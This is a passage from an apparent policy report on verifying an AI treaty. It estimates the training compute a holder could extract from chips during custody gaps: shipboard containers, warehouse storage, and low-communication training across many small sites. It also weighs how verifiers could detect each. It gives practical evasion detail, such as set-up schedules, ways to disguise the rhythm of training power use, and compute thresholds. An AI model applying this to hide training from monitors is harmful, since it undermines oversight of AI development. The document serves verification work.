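Ships already supply electricity to refrigerated containers, or reefers. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Reefer Power Outlet* gives the usual rating of a socket as 32 amps at 380 or 440 volts. The supply is three-phase, so at 440 volts each socket can supply 1.73 × 440 × 32, or about 24 kilovolt-amperes. For modern server power supplies, that is nearly the same as 24 kilowatts.

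An eight-H100 server needs 10.2 kilowatts. One socket can power at most two of these servers, which together need 20.4 kilowatts, because three would need 30.6 kilowatts. At 380 volts, the socket supplies only 21 kilovolt-amperes, which is barely enough for two servers.

Sixteen H100s running for 21 days give 336 chip-days, or 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Their total would pass the Monitored Threshold on day 19. The cautious assumptions give 2.9 × 10²² FLOP.

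In practice one server is more likely than two. Containerhandbuch's *8.1.1 Electrical data in accordance with ISO 1496-2*, part of a German handbook on container transport, explains that a refrigerated container may not draw more than 15 kilowatts, regardless of how much the socket can deliver. Two servers at full load exceed that limit even without cooling. If an air conditioner moves three units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses, which is a reasonable assumption, two servers and their cooling need 27 kilowatts, more than even the socket can deliver. One server and its cooling need 13.6 kilowatts, which is within the container limit, and the server would yield 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

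The holder could save the air conditioner's power by blowing sea air through the container instead, but the servers need one or the other. In a closed 12-metre container, two servers would warm the air from 20°C to their 30°C limit in about 40 seconds if nothing else absorbed the heat.

The servers also need a transformer. They run on 200 to 240 volts, and Containerhandbuch notes that the reefer supply has no neutral line, so the holder can't get a lower voltage by connecting between one phase and neutral. Mobile transformers are ordinary equipment at container terminals, so this is an inconvenience at most.

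This should be a minor concern for a verifier. Even with both servers running, a crossing would yield only about 6% of the annual output of the 16-chip cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored, and it would take much more effort than running that cluster.

### A data centre in one container

A purpose-built container could hold more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. They base this on a commercial product from Vertiv, which has two to six cooling units among the racks and sends the heat to condensers outside.

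At one kilowatt per chip, the computing equipment draws 100 kilowatts before cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a historical range of 25 to 40% of total electricity for cooling and ventilation in air-cooled data centres on land. At those shares, the container would draw 133 to 167 kilowatts in total. Microsoft's experimental underwater data centre, Project Natick, used only 3% of its power for cooling, so with seawater cooling the total could be as low as 103 kilowatts.

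At 133 kilowatts, the container uses about 67,000 kilowatt-hours in 21 days. A diesel generator of this size typically produces 3.7 kilowatt-hours per litre, so it would burn about 860 litres a day and 18,000 litres over the crossing. That much fuel weighs 15 tonnes and would fill most of a 20-foot tank container.

The table also includes the same container with a GB200 rack instead of H100 servers, again with a quarter of its power going to cooling. The fuel figures are based on the same generator in every case, although servers plugged into the socket would use the ship's own generator.

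| | Two servers on one socket | Container with 100 H100s | Container with a GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 16 | 100 | 182 |
| Electrical load | 20 kW, without cooling | 133 kW | 176 kW |
| Energy in 21 days | 10,300 kWh | 67,000 kWh | 89,000 kWh |
| Diesel in 21 days | 2,800 litres | 18,000 litres | 24,000 litres |
| FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | 1.1 × 10²² | 7.2 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ |
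| FLOP (8-bit, 50%) | 2.9 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ |

The H100 container reaches the Monitored Threshold in three days but does not reach the Strict Post-training Threshold by the end of the crossing. The GB200 container passes both. A container with its own generator can keep running after it leaves the ship, so the H100 container would also pass both if it had enough fuel for the whole 37.6 days that Flexport measures to the West Coast.

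A container could physically run more than a hundred chips. Teague and colleagues describe a design by the American company Subsea Cloud that holds about 800 servers in a 20-foot container, immersed in a cooling fluid, and draws about one megawatt. That is enough power for roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. Running them for three weeks would yield 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and burn about 136,000 litres of diesel. However, the design relies on the surrounding sea for cooling, and Teague and colleagues found no independent confirmation that the company operates one.

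The holder could draw on the ship's power instead of a generator. The 133 kilowatts needed is about the supply for nine refrigerated containers at 15 kilowatts each. Using the ship's power would require new wiring and the cooperation of the ship's engineers, which a state with its own ships could arrange more easily than a customer of a commercial line. A generator on a commercial ship would also need the carrier's consent, because it has to stand in the open air, where the crew would hear it for three weeks.

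### What it takes to run servers at sea

Companies are now designing and testing floating data centres, and their work shows that power is the main difficulty. Elliott Bay Design Group, a firm of naval architects, worked on a 10 to 12 megawatt floating data centre in Stockton, California. The firm's Mike Complita explains in MarineLink's *Floating Data Centers* that without a shore connection, the generators, fuel, exhausts and backup equipment can take up more space than the data centre. This fits the container calculation, in which the fuel alone needs half as much deck as the computers.

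Most of the projects avoid the problem by staying near land. The Singaporean shipbuilder Seatrium plans to moor its 30-megawatt barge at a jetty, the trade magazine Offshore reports, though the barge would generate its own power. Maruccia's *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers* describes converted ships that would stay in port and use land-based connections. Marine Technology News reports that such a conversion would take about a year. A group led by the Japanese shipping company NYK has also chosen quayside mooring as a first step. According to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026), access, telecommunications and independent power are still significant challenges farther offshore.

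Some designs depend less on land. ABS (2026), an American body that certifies ships, has given approval in principle to a 200-megawatt floating data centre by Samsung Heavy Industries and is reviewing a 50-megawatt one in more detail. The smaller design can run on its own power or on a supply from land. Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, proposes offshore units of 0.5 to 1 megawatt that run on waves, sunlight and batteries. None of these projects is a cargo ship that runs computations during a voyage.

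Equipment is easy to cool if it can use seawater. Natick's second module was a steel cylinder 12.2 metres long and 2.8 metres across, about the size of a shipping container. Teague and colleagues report that it held 864 servers, drew 240 kilowatts and ran on the seabed off Orkney for two years. A container on a ship has no contact with the water, so it must release its heat into the air. At 133 kilowatts, it gives off as much heat as nine refrigerated containers at their limit. Wind would help on deck, but in a hold full of other cargo the ship's ventilation would have to remove the heat.

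Salt and motion are less well understood. NYK (2025) planned to put a containerised data centre on a small float in Yokohama that autumn, partly to measure salt damage. Maruccia reports in *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* that Samsung Heavy Industries is also checking for damage from humidity, salt and vibration. Complita sees little risk from motion in a sheltered harbour but expects it to affect servers, cooling and generators in open water. Shippers already fit shock and tilt indicators to racks that are switched off, and racks that are running also have spinning fans and, in some cases, coolant under pressure.

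But these companies need equipment that works for years. Corrosion that would ruin a commercial project may hardly matter to a holder who needs the equipment for only one three-week crossing. It matters somewhat more if the holder has to deliver the chips in good condition, and an inspector might even infer from salt on the heat sinks that sea air had flowed over them.

The lack of hands-on maintenance should limit computation only slightly during a crossing. Teague and colleagues consider maintenance the greatest obstacle to training underwater, citing Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is about one interruption per 2,100 chip-days, or one per three-week crossing for a container of 100 chips as reliable as Meta's data centre. Even at ten times that rate, the container could restart from a checkpoint every other day and lose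 little work.

The holder probably wouldn't need a technician on board. Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years with nobody inside, although the module was full of dry nitrogen and had no graphics processors. If one of the container's 13 servers failed on the first day and nobody replaced it, the run would lose about 8% of its output.

### Why ten containers are not one large computer

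Ten containers of 100 chips each would together yield 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the Strict Threshold, if all the chips could work on one model. Chips within a container are easy to link. Teague and colleagues give a reach of about three metres for the copper cables that connect neighbouring racks and about 50 metres for the usual optical cables, which is enough to connect any two points in a 12-metre container.

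Distance is only part of the difficulty in linking containers to one another. A fifty-metre link would span several stacks, and other optical equipment reaches much farther. A reefer socket carries no fast data link, so somebody would have to lay fibre after loading and remove it before unloading, and many containers are out of reach once the stacks are full. Carriers also place containers according to weight and unloading port, so two from the same customer may end up at opposite ends of the ship with thousands of tonnes of cargo between them.

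Without a fast link between containers, each would train its own model, unless the holder used methods designed for slow connections. A verifier can therefore assess commercially shipped containers one at a time, at least at first. This doesn't apply if the holder controls the whole ship and can put the containers side by side and wire them together.

At the extreme, that ship could be a floating data centre with 10 megawatts for computing. It could run about 10,000 H100-equivalents and perform 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three weeks, more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. If seawater cooling kept the overhead to 3%, the computing would burn about 1.4 million litres of fuel. Converting the ship would also take about a year in a shipyard, where satellites and port inspectors could see it.

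### Running under way or stopping at a building

It would be simpler for the holder to run the chips in a building with mains electricity during the same three weeks. If driving, installing and repacking take seven days, each chip runs for 14 days instead of 21 and yields a third less computation than it would at sea.

The building makes up for this by running more chips. A one-megawatt supply could run about 1,000 H100-equivalents on a single network, which would yield 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, almost seven times as much as the H100 container. The chips don't need special containers, and technicians can reach them. Even the single GB200 rack in a storeroom yields more computation in two weeks than 100 H100s do in three weeks at sea.

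Teague and colleagues similarly judge underwater data centres a much harder route than ordinary industrial buildings, where deliveries and staff attract no attention. Satellites are also unlikely to find a building of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones.

A verifier should therefore take the detour more seriously than the powered container. The powered container is also easier to check, because an inspector looking inside before loading would see the cooling units and the electrical supply. A detour leaves nothing to see at loading, but it would show up in a record of where the consignment stopped and for how long, such as the GPS tracking in Baker's hypothetical treaty.

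Waiting before and after the crossing also takes up much of the trip. Shanghai to Los Angeles takes 15 to 20 days by sea, while Flexport measures 37.6 days from the factory to leaving the destination port. The shipment spends the other 18 to 23 days waiting at the factory, in port yards and at anchor. Long pauses can also be deliberate and innocent, because forwarders hold AI equipment at hubs in Singapore and San Francisco so that it arrives in the order a data centre needs it.

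Requiring air freight would remove the ocean crossing but not the time on the ground. Dimerco gives five to eight days for door-to-door air freight, of which a direct flight takes about half a day. Running 1,000 chips for one of the other days would yield 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, three times what two servers on a reefer socket produce in the whole crossing.

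## Ten thousand accelerators in a warehouse for one to three months

A shipment that waits a few days at a port gives its holder little time to build what is needed to run the chips. Chips in long-term storage may wait for months, and a warehouse can hold far more of them than a container. Suppose one building holds 10,000 H100-equivalents for 30 to 90 days. Under the default assumptions, they perform 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so they would pass the Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP after 70 hours of running, reach 10²⁵ in 29 days and reach 3 × 10²⁵ in 88 days. Under the cautious assumptions, they would pass the Strict Threshold in 28 hours and perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

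So a month of uninterrupted running would also exceed the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which is ten times as high. But the operators would spend much of that month converting the warehouse into a data centre.

### Accelerators already wait for power

Chips are already stored for long periods without any agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in 2025 that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him attributing this to a shortage of "warm shells", which TechRadar explains are empty data-centre buildings ready for hardware.

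Business Insider reported in October 2026, from internal emails written in August, that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks that month and about $3 billion more every month after that. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, reports that some of the equipment went to warehouses to wait for electricity. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) adds that some AWS sites have floor space for more racks but no power for them. TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason* reports that one AWS team had no "clear forecasted path" for installing its racks.

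At roughly $4 million a rack, $3 billion buys 750 racks, or about 136,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 in this case would be 55 racks worth $220 million, about two days of AWS's expected deliveries.

Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* points out that the emails give expected deliveries, and that no public figure exists for how many racks are in storage or how long they wait. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reports that an Amazon spokesperson called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where it will go. Infobae cites an estimate by Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips are in storage or without power across the industry. That would be 50,000 to 75,000 racks with 3.6 to 5.4 million accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Zitron's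 estimate seems too high to rely on, since it would mean that roughly a fifth to a quarter of them are idle.

Trade restrictions can also keep chips in storage. *Сотни тысяч видеокарт зависли на складах* (November 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong warehouses. They were meant for Chinese customers, but Beijing had not agreed to large-scale imports. An H200 has the same 16-bit speed as an H100. If all 600,000 ran together, they would pass the Strict Threshold in 70 minutes, but they would need about 600 megawatts and, if they are loose modules, 75,000 host servers.

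A verifier can't treat three months in a warehouse as suspicious in itself, because waits like these may be long. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months and cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50% of the AI data centres planned in the United States for 2026 will be late or cancelled. Tom's Hardware reports that AWS faces waits of up to seven years for a grid connection at new European sites.

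The reason for the storage matters more. An owner that stores chips because it cannot find electricity will also have trouble powering them secretly. That obstacle would disappear under an agreement that requires chips to be switched off, because the data centres that used to run them would have spare power.

### What the holder would have to supply

Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent gives a load of 10 megawatts, which is somewhat low for actual H100s. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s with their servers and switches draw about 150 megawatts, or 15 megawatts per 10,000. Singh cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that accelerators use only about 40% of a frontier data centre's electricity at peak. Ten thousand H100s alone draw 7 megawatts, so on that estimate the whole site would need about 17.5 megawatts.

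Newer racks need less. IBTimes UK gives a maximum of 142 kilowatts for a GB300 rack, so 55 of them draw up to 7.8 megawatts. According to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, NVIDIA says cooling, power distribution and conversion take 20% of the electricity entering an AI data centre. That would bring the total to 9.8 megawatts.

Ten megawatts is about 70 times what a small commercial building's 400-amp supply can deliver. A holder could not count on getting a new connection in time, because the wait for a high-power transformer in the United States can now reach five years, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China* (2026). The site would need to have a large supply already, as a former factory might. Diesel generators are the alternative, but at 3.7 kilowatt-hours per litre they would burn about 65,000 litres a day, enough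 to fill roughly two road tankers.

Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Air-cooled servers could use outside air, but removing 10 megawatts of heat would take about 550 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 15°C. That is enough to replace all the air in a 100,000-cubic-metre warehouse every three minutes. Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers at this scale, and consider cooling towers economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The GB300 racks would put about 6.5 megawatts of heat into their coolant. Five of the 1,350-kilowatt coolant distribution units that GIGABYTE lists could handle that load if the building supplied enough water.

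A single training run also needs a fast network between the servers, usually called a fabric. Teague and colleagues describe a reference design for 8,192 accelerators with 256 leaf switches, which connect to the servers, and 36 spine switches, which connect the leaves to each other. At the same ratios, 10,000 accelerators would need about 310 leaf switches and 44 spine switches. If every accelerator has one link to a leaf switch and the leaves have as many links to the spines as to the accelerators, technicians have to install about 20,000 cables, many of them optical.

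The newer racks also make the networking easier. Fifty-five of them contain 3,960 accelerators, so they would need about 8,000 cables under the same assumptions, and built-in switches already link the 72 accelerators inside each rack. A verifier who inspects a store should look for installed switches and fibre, because switched-off chips don't need them. A big power supply is weaker evidence, since a former factory might have one for unrelated reasons.

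Data storage is a minor problem. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on six trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than this warehouse could do in 30 days. The training text would fill about 12 terabytes and each checkpoint about 5. A single eight-H100 server has 30 terabytes of data drives, and the warehouse would contain 1,250 such servers. Those drives would be enough without a separate storage system, though the holder would need software that copies checkpoints between servers so that no single failure destroys them.

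Skilled workers are scarcer. Infobae reports that Prashant Kalyanaraman, an infrastructure executive at AWS, told his team that plumbers and electricians are so hard to find in West Texas that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers. Amazon's projects there last two or three years, and fitting out a warehouse is a much smaller job. It would still take perhaps a hundred people, any of whom could later talk to an inspector.

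### Where the first three weeks would go

The best-known fast build is Colossus, the 100,000-accelerator cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. In October 2024, NVIDIA announced that training had begun 19 days after the first rack arrived, and that the building and the computer together had taken 122 days. These figures are a company's account of its own success, and training may have started on only part of the cluster. xAI also had power and cooling ready before the racks arrived and never had to pack the racks up again.

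Most of those 122 days would not use up a holder's time with the chips either. Work on electricity, cooling and network cables needs no accelerators, so the holder can finish much of it before the custody gap begins. The table gives a rough schedule for the work that has to wait for the chips, for 1,250 air-cooled servers in a warehouse that already has power and cooling. The days are assumptions, because there seem to be no measured times for a temporary installation like this.

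| Step | Days | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack and place the servers | 3 | 20 crews place about 20 servers a day each |
| Connect power and check cooling | 3 | The building's own equipment already works |
| Connect the network | 5 | 40 technicians finish 100 cables a day each |
| Test under load and replace bad parts | 5 | Spare parts are on site |
| Dismantle and repack | 4 | The same crews work without testing |
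| Total | 20 | |

A 30-day custody gap then leaves ten days to run the chips. In that time, ten thousand chips would yield 100,000 chip-days, or 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of what the full 30 days would yield but still more than three times the Strict Threshold.

| Custody gap | FLOP without set-up | FLOP after 20 days of set-up | The same, cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |
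| 60 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

Set-up reduces the yield by two-thirds in a 30-day gap but by less than a quarter in a 90-day one. To keep this consignment below the Strict Threshold, a verifier would have to check the chips at least every 22 days, or every 21 on the cautious assumptions. These limits depend almost entirely on the guess that set-up takes 20 days. If it took only ten, a 22-day gap would leave 12 days of running, enough for 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

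The budget also assumes that no chip runs until the whole cluster is ready. A holder could instead start training on the first servers and add others as technicians finish them. If the chips came into use at a steady rate over the 16 days of installation, they would add 80,000 chip-days and raise the total for the 30-day gap from 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The higher total is an upper bound because it allows no time for testing and ignores the interruption each expansion would cause.

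The holder also doesn't have to use all 10,000 chips. A thousand of them need about one megawatt and far fewer cables, so set-up might take five days. They would yield 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a 90-day gap, nearly three times the Strict Threshold, and 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a 30-day gap, just short of it. For long gaps, a verifier therefore has to worry about buildings with much less than 10 megawatts of power.

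### Failures during the run

Large clusters break down often, even in good data centres. Meta's Llama 3 run had about one unexpected interruption per 2,100 chip-days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have one every five hours, or 47 in ten days and about 426 in 90 days of running.

Each interruption stops the whole run, because all the chips work on one model and none can continue without the others. After a restart, they also have to repeat any work done since the last checkpoint. Teague and colleagues note that a data centre on land can restore training within minutes and finish full repairs within hours. If each interruption delayed the run by 15 minutes in all, 47 of them would add up to about 12 hours, or 5% of the ten-day run.

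A cluster that technicians put together in two weeks would probably do worse. According to Teague and colleagues, common problems include network links that fail intermittently, accelerators that disappear from their server's internal connections, and memory errors. Technicians often have to fix these by hand, for example by reseating an optical connector or cleaning dust from a fibre. Warehouses are dusty, and every connector in this one would be recently installed. NVIDIA's figures, reported by TechRadar, suggest that even ordinary AI data centres waste about 10% of the electricity they take from the grid because of incorrectly configured racks, failures and restarts.

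If interruptions were ten times as frequent as at Meta, they would come every half hour and take up about half of the ten days, but the run would still yield 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Failures would have to waste about 70% of the running time to keep the run below the Strict Threshold. A holder facing that many failures could also lose less time by splitting the cluster into smaller groups or leaving out the worst servers. Unreliability would probably lower the yield below what the formula gives, but a verifier shouldn't count on it for protection.

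Some failures are worse than lost time because the hardware can corrupt a calculation without any error message, and the damage may spread through the model before anyone notices. Engineers usually find the faulty chips by running long tests under load, but a holder in a hurry would be most tempted to cut this part of set-up.

### A hall that is already wired

A storage hall that is itself a data centre needs almost none of this work, because the racks and network are already in place and the cooling worked before it was turned off. If restarting and testing take one day, a 30-day lapse in monitoring yields 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times what the warehouse could produce. The longest lapse that keeps the total below the Strict Threshold falls from about 22 days to less than four, or to little more than two on the cautious assumptions.

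This is probably the more common case under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because chips that owners power off in large data centres would not travel. An operator who can cut power to a whole facility from a single point can also restore it from there, so a verifier needs continuous evidence that the power stays off.

AWS's half-empty sites suggest an intermediate arrangement, in which racks are installed and cabled but have no power. Whether the chips can run then depends on the grid connection, which takes years to get and is easy for an inspector to check. A warehouse can also become a wired hall if the cables and cooling equipment stay behind when the first consignment leaves, and the next consignment then needs much less set-up.

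A verifier who can choose where chips are held should therefore pick places with little or no electricity. On the cautious assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 11,700 chip-days, or 130 H100-equivalents running continuously for 90 days. GB300 racks need about 0.78 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or about 100 kilowatts in total. A building with a smaller supply could not exceed the Strict Threshold in 90 days with this generation of racks, however many it held, unless somebody brought in generators. For a 30-day gap, the limit is about 300 kilowatts. Both limits would have to be lowered as newer racks do more computation with the same electricity.

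### What a satellite or a utility can see

Outsiders could also notice a running warehouse without going inside. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's review, data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but smaller ones are much harder to detect.

Ten megawatts of computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers or chillers they need are unusual beside a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. For 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets are enough. For 100, the equipment looks like ordinary air conditioning.

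The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from Joshua Clymer's image classifier, and the four smaller data centres it missed had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The test therefore contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that the figure assumes no deliberate concealment, and they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tries to conceal them.

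This warehouse is right at that limit, and a satellite would have only weeks to detect it. The 1,000-chip version is well below the limit.

A constant load of 10 megawatts in electricity records gives a verifier a reason to look at a building, but it doesn't identify AI chips. Computers that train AI models day and night draw a high, flat load, while most commercial buildings use less electricity at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can show similar loads in a utility's records. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

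All of this concerns unknown sites. A declared store is easier to check because the verifier knows where it is and what it should look like. A building full of switched-off chips should use little electricity and should not need to run big chillers. Satellite images can also help set an upper limit on what a known site could be running. Tom's Hardware reports that analysts used them to examine xAI's second cluster, Colossus 2, and found about 350 megawatts of cooling at a site that xAI claimed had a gigawatt of capacity. Sensors for vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions also become useful at a known site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular place, since they have to be close to it.

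To deal with unknown sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because such a search may fail. It also proposes accounting for how every chip spends its time, until too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Long storage makes this much harder. Ten thousand chips left unmonitored for 30 days add 7.2 million unverified chip-hours, and about 700,000 are enough to reach the Strict Threshold.

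### What a power meter would add

An electricity meter at the warehouse could remove most of that uncertainty. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the most detailed recent study of meters, examines whether a meter on a data centre's supply can distinguish training from answering users. During training, the chips calculate together, then draw less power while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Power use follows no steady rhythm when the chips are answering users, because requests arrive irregularly.

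The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so a test for one fixed frequency can miss it. Kimpson and colleagues instead use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. They tested it on simulated five-minute recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 without, and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. The method detected every run when the drift was small or moderate and 96% when it was greatest. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

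They also tested eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm, and most barely affected detection. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still detected 87% of those runs, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that the model needed 93% more computation to learn as much. With that overhead, the warehouse's 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve only as much as about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training, although the full amount would count towards the threshold.

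These results come from simulations, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real data centre. They point out that other regular workloads can set off the alarm, and that batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. The method is also designed to detect only training in which all the chips work in step.

At a separate store, the verifier only needs to check whether any chips are running, because no work of any kind is allowed there. Lights and security for a large warehouse might draw 50 kilowatts, and 10,000 running chips would draw about 200 times as much. An ordinary meter would show the difference within minutes. The meter's total would also help reveal past use, because even on the cautious assumptions, GB300 racks would use about 220 megawatt-hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while the lights and security would use 36 megawatt-hours in a month.

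The comparison is harder when stored chips share a supply with a working data centre. A site that draws 100 megawatts uses 72,000 megawatt-hours a month, and an extra 220 would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Kimpson and colleagues' method could help, but they tested it only on training runs that made up at least 20% of the load, and 10,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000 would account for only about 10%. A separate supply with its own meter for the stored racks would solve this. The meter would not measure electricity from a generator or a second cable, so inspectors would have to check the building for both.

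## Many small consignments training one model over the internet

A storeroom with two H100 servers would not stand out in satellite images or electricity records, and it hardly matters by itself. A hundred of these storerooms would hold 1,600 accelerators, which would pass the Strict Threshold in less than three weeks if they could all work on one model. Whether they can depends on how much data the sites have to exchange.

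### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A large training run usually divides its text among many copies of the same model, a method called data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy and uses its own batch of text to calculate a gradient. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the model's predictions. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy before starting the next batch.

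This keeps the copies identical, but the gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters and has to cross the network at every step. The chips in an ordinary data centre update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

Home internet connections are far too slow for many small consignments to train one model together. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

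### How low-communication training works

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, sets out the method:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of local steps, without contacting the others.
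3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is called an outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients. With M sites, the average is (1/M) × the sum of (old parameters − new parameters).
5. An outer update applies this average to the old parameters. It also includes momentum, which means that it continues some of the movement from earlier rounds. Every site copies the result and returns to step 2.

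With 100 local steps between exchanges, the sites send a hundredth of the data that ordinary training would. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the average is a less useful correction than a fresh gradient. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured this in small experiments with two sites, using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 34.1 with an exchange at every step to 35.4 with 128 local steps and 36.4 with 512. With four sites, the 128-step run did slightly better than ordinary training, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

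Streaming DiLoCo eases the traffic problem further by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them one at a time while training continues. This lowers the peak load on the connection, and the chips spend much less time waiting. Other variants compress the outer gradient, for example by sending only its largest values and storing the remainder to add to the next round.

### What one exchange costs

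A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Sending it at one gigabit a second takes about 19 minutes. If a central server returns the averaged fragments while the site is still sending the rest, the whole exchange takes little longer.

The time lost depends on how much computing a site does between exchanges. In the run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site processed about 393,000 tokens per step. With a 70-billion-parameter model, such a step takes about 1.65 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 26 seconds on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation. The table assumes that a site stops computing during exchanges. The last column uses the compression from *Covenant-72B*, which would shrink each exchange to about 1.9 gigabytes.

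| Local steps between exchanges | Computing time between exchanges | Time lost at 1 Gbit/s, uncompressed | Time lost at 100 Mbit/s, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 seconds | 98% | 85% |
| 30 | 13 minutes | 59% | 16% |
| 100 | 43 minutes | 30% | 6% |
| 500 | 3.6 hours | 8% | 1% |

With streaming, even an uncompressed 19-minute exchange could run during 43 minutes of computing and add almost no time. Connection speed is therefore a weak safeguard at the speeds ordinary businesses can buy, but it matters at the lowest speeds. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a simulator to estimate the cost of the cheapest hardware that could do the work of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years from small sites. The estimate is $12.9 million if each site has a connection of one gigabit a second, $30.7 million at 100 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits.

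Rahman considers it unrealistic to cap everyone's internet speed. But switched-off chips in a declared store do not need a connection, so a verifier could require the storage room to have none. Inspectors would also have to check for wireless links.

### The record so far

INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was the first well-known large run of this kind. The model had 10 billion parameters, and training used up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. Epoch AI estimates the total at 6 × 10²² FLOP. The sites computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged results for 8.3 minutes, so they were computing 82% of the time.

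Training Covenant-72B took about eight times as much computation, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 sites contributed at once, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators, for a total of roughly 400 H100-equivalents. The sites exchanged compressed updates after every 30 local steps, or 20 minutes. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average with connections limited to 500 megabits a second down and 110 up, so the sites were computing 94.5% of the time.

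The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its compression, by which each update should be about two gigabytes. Uploading that much at 110 megabits a second would take well over two minutes. But if the upload were the only delay, the loss would still be only about 11%.

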